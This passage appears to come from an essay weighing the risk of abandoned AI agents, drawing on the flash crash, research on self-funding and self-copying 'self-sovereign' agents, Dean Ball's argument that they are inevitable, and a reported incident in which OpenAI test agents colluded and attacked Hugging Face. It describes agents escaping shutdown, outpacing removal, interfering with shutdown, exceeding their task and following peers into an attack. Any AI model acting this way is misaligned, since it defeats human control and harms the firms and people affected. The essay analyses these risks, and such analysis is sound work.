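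High-frequency traders, whose computers rarely hold anything for long, bought many of these contracts and soon began selling them on. They then traded largely with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. All of these trades counted as volume. A program that sells a fixed share of the volume sells faster when volume rises, even if there are hardly any new buyers.

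The contract lost about 3 per cent in four minutes, and the selling spread to ordinary shares. Many firms' trading systems paused or withdrew, leaving so few buyers and sellers that shares in some well-known companies traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard ended the fall in the futures market at 2:45:28 by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, the price began to recover, and by three o'clock most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

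People still disagree about the causes. The exchange, which earns money from automated trading, concluded from its own investigation that such trading had helped steady the market. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing large orders he planned to cancel. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) accepts that many factors contributed and that observers weigh them differently.

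The committee said the five-second halt had worked but doubted that five seconds would be long enough after genuinely bad news, so it recommended considering a second, longer stage. It also questioned whether large automated orders should ever be able to trade far below the market price without a pause for human review. By then the regulators and exchanges had introduced a pause of at least five minutes in trading any large company's shares if their price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. One drawback of these pauses is that a single mistaken trade can trigger one.

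The owners of the programs in the flash crash were at work and had not forgotten them, and many of the systems that withdrew were waiting for senior staff to check and restart them. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can amplify each other's actions even under supervision, and that a sudden mass withdrawal can make things worse. A company that switched off all its unclaimed agents at once might cause similar problems.

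Forgotten agents that send each other emails or web requests have no central exchange that can pause them all for five seconds. They are also much slower. An agent on a half-hourly heartbeat can respond to another agent only 48 times a day, which gives people hours to step in if anyone is watching, though an agent that wakes for every message can respond much faster. But to cause a crash, forgotten agents would need to handle enough money or traffic to affect everyone else, and nothing suggests that they do.

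### Agents that pay for themselves

Most forgotten agents stop sooner or later because somebody stops paying for them. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider agents that would keep running anyway. They call an agent self-sovereign if it can work without supervision, earn and spend its own money, move or copy itself between machines, and adapt when conditions change. They expect agents to become self-sovereign in four stages.

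| Level | What the agent can do | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools, with accounts, computing and money from a person | Closing the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shutting down the machine it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3 | Rent new machines and copy itself to them | Removing copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Also rewrite its own tools and methods | The same, except that the copies adapt to whatever people try |

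The flat-hunter's agent is at level 1. To reach level 2, an agent's expected income over some period, E[R], has to be at least as large as its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are for running the model, using tools, renting a machine, paying transaction fees and repeating failed work.

Earning enough to cover their own costs was hard for the agents that Qu and colleagues reviewed. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which one leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent attempting $100 jobs would earn an average of $2.50 per attempt, and would lose money if each attempt cost more than that. Newer models probably do better. An agent that succeeded 25 per cent of the time could spend up to $25 per attempt without losing money.

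Some easier ways of making money already come close to covering an agent's costs. One developer reported that an agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Another system can reportedly run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and that running cost would make a small profit, but the figures come from different systems, and the developer's claim covers a single week. An agent that does almost nothing would need much less money to keep running. At the prices assumed earlier, a half-hourly heartbeat costs about $7 a week, so a few hundred dollars in a wallet would last most of a year.

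Partly self-funding agents already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing, and create successors. A study of the project found that some agents survived and others died out. The agents run inside sealed hardware that can keep an agent's keys secret even from the person who launched it. But Qu and colleagues say that most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually joke cryptocurrencies, and could fail if a platform changed its rules. They know of no agent that has reached level 4.

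A self-funding agent may also change once its owner has gone. If a thousand abandoned agents try different ways of earning money, the ones still running after a year will be those whose methods earned enough to keep them running, whether or not anyone would have approved of them. Qu and colleagues warn that crime may earn more than honest work, and think that safety training would reduce this risk but not remove it.

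The weakest step in the argument is that an agent could earn enough to cover its running costs for years without help, even as prices, platforms and rules change. No public evidence shows an agent doing this. A forgotten agent is especially unlikely to do it, because its owner set it up for another purpose and usually never gave it a wallet.

### When copies outrun removals

An agent at level 3 can survive the loss of any one machine. Qu and colleagues say that its family of copies persists if new copies appear faster than people remove them. Even a small difference between the two rates has a large effect over time. Suppose each copy makes an average of 0.10 new copies a day. If hosts remove 0.12 copies a day for each existing copy, a family of 1,000 shrinks to about 165 in 90 days. If the removal rate is 0.08, the family grows to about 6,000.

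But a small family can die out by chance even if it copies itself faster than hosts remove the copies. At a copying rate of 0.10 and a removal rate of 0.08, a family that starts with one copy has an 80 per cent chance (0.08 ÷ 0.10) of eventually dying out, if each copy's fate is independent of the others'. A family that starts with ten copies has only about an 11 per cent chance, so hosts can achieve most by acting early.

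The UK AI Security Institute has found that models have become much better in controlled tests at the skills self-replication requires, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's files to a new machine. Using these skills separately in a test is still easier than combining them on the open internet, where hosting companies require payment and remove abusive customers. In some experiments, models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, though the results depend heavily on the set-up.

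A forgotten agent that calls a commercial model can copy its runtime, notes and credentials to another machine, but not the model itself. The copy still sends its requests to the same provider, which can refuse them all. Only an agent that runs on an open-weight model, or has stolen a model's files, can avoid depending on the provider.

### Dean Ball's case that such agents are inevitable

Writing in Hyperdimensional in 2026, Ball argues that nothing will prevent self-sovereign agents, an idea he takes from Song and her co-authors. He reasons that companies want agents that can work for long periods and solve their own problems, which are the abilities an agent needs to support itself, and that no safety method or law can bind every developer on Earth. He also says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release such agents.

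Ball thinks the one limit built into the technology is the cost of running it. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy, but every copy of a large model needs a lot of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. If many agents compete for the same online work, they may drive the price down until they barely cover their running costs. Ball expects that some would turn to crime, including blackmail based on secrets they find in public data. He also admits that the work available may not pay enough for many agents to support themselves.

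This admission weakens his argument as a prediction of catastrophe. Ball may well be right that somebody will release a self-sovereign agent, since it takes only one determined person. Whether thousands of these agents survive depends on their income and on how quickly hosts remove them, and the essay leaves both open. Qu and colleagues similarly answer that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". But a catastrophe would depend on prevalence, unless a single agent is extremely capable.

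Ball opposes a complete ban because it would push law-abiding agents into crime. He wants every agent to have a permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number. Businesses could use it to trace an ordinary agent to its user. A self-sovereign agent would have its own identifier, so businesses could refuse to deal with it and freeze its money if it broke the law. People could still post anonymously online but couldn't rent large amounts of computing anonymously. Ball concedes that nobody is close to building such a system.

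Ball's job gives him an interest in arguing that self-sovereign agents were always inevitable, because then no AI company is to blame for them, as one reader complained in the comments. But he also calls the prospect dangerous and apologises for not having written about it plainly before, which a company would not normally choose as advertising.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) gives a fictional example of such an agent. A rejected man gives a bot his former girlfriend's photos, location, fears and food allergies, and tells it to terrorise her, avoid detection and copy itself. The bot sends food she is allergic to to her home and applies for credit cards in her name. When she moves, it works out her new location from a selfie. The man later changes his mind but can't stop the bot, because it runs on thousands of computers and its copies coordinate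 through cryptic posts from an anonymous account.

Unlike Zittrain's grudge-holder, this man remembers his bot, but he is no better off. The bot doesn't have to earn money because it runs on other people's computers without their knowledge, which avoids Ball's limit on running costs. Most hijacked home computers are too weak to run the largest models, though, so the scenario depends on smaller models becoming good enough.

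### What the attack on Hugging Face adds

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of what a large group of agents can do together. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them carried out the attack, which lasted six days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine before OpenAI realised that they were its own.

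The agents also influenced each other. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but went ahead, and Help Net Security quotes its recorded reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This is a reason to doubt that agents' mistakes will always be independent and roughly cancel out.

The agents had gone badly outside their instructions, but they were not self-sovereign, because they never left OpenAI's machines. Ball points out that they didn't copy their models elsewhere or try to rent computing power, so somebody could still have shut them down as a last resort.

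They also had advantages that forgotten agents lack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were running under reduced safeguards in tests of their hacking ability, and that a highly capable, unreleased model was mainly responsible for the incident. The agents also found a way to communicate through their shared infrastructure. Forgotten agents at different companies mostly use weaker models, have no hacking task and don't know that the others exist.

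### The case for ordinary maintenance

Many people in business software think forgotten agents are a housekeeping problem. The chief product officer of Kantata, a business-software company, argues in TechRadar that agent sprawl is "not a civilization risk" and that companies should worry about old credentials, leaked data, conflicting answers to customers, and five teams paying for five agents that do the same job. The officer also claims that experts regard a rogue-agent apocalypse as closer to science fiction than fact, but names none of them.

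The record so far supports this view better than the article does. Companies have neglected servers, accounts and scripts for decades. They have lost money and had data stolen, but the damage has usually stayed within a few firms. Even Knight Capital's disaster lasted only a morning. Nearly all forgotten agents also depend on a host or a model provider that can cut them off. The remedies are familiar and fairly cheap, since most involve keeping a list of agents, naming an owner for each and cancelling old keys.

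People who sell maintenance have a reason to prefer this view, because it makes a frightening problem one their products can solve. The Kantata executive recommends building agents in a single controlled environment, around a "super-agent" that contains the company's rules and creates all the others. That would make agents easier to find, but it would also make a shared mistake more likely, because every agent could inherit a faulty rule from the super-agent.

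*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* takes a middle position. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex systems will have serious accidents however well people manage them. The essay argues that accidents are welcome when people can study them afterwards, because the Morris worm led to the first team for coordinating responses to computer emergencies. That team began with four part-time workers, and a wider network took until about 2005 to build. Maintenance may therefore be the right answer but come too late if agents improve faster than the institutions that look after them.

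### Evidence that would favour each view

A large provider could pause agents whose owners haven't signed in for six months, a few at a time and with warnings, and record who complains. If hardly anyone did, and the agents' logs showed little but idle heartbeats, that would considerably strengthen the maintenance view. Researchers could also wake thousands of test agents with the same misleading email. Few and varied mistakes would support the maintenance view, but if most of the agents made the same serious mistake, that would support the catastrophic view.

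One confirmed attack that used the same method to steer dormant agents at many companies would show that the danger from outsiders goes beyond weak settings. A loop among unattended agents would be strong evidence of danger from feedback between systems if it moved real prices or blocked a service people rely on, and no single company could stop it.

Self-funding agents are the easiest to test, because their transactions leave records. Qu and colleagues want benchmarks that count an agent's costs as well as its income. A researcher could give a hundred agents $500 each, with no further help, and publish a year of their accounts. If nearly all went bankrupt, running costs would be as strong a limit as Ball hopes. If even a few paid their bills all year, changed hosts when somebody removed them and left working copies behind, forgetting an agent would be much more serious, because an owner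 who later remembered it might no longer be able to stop it.
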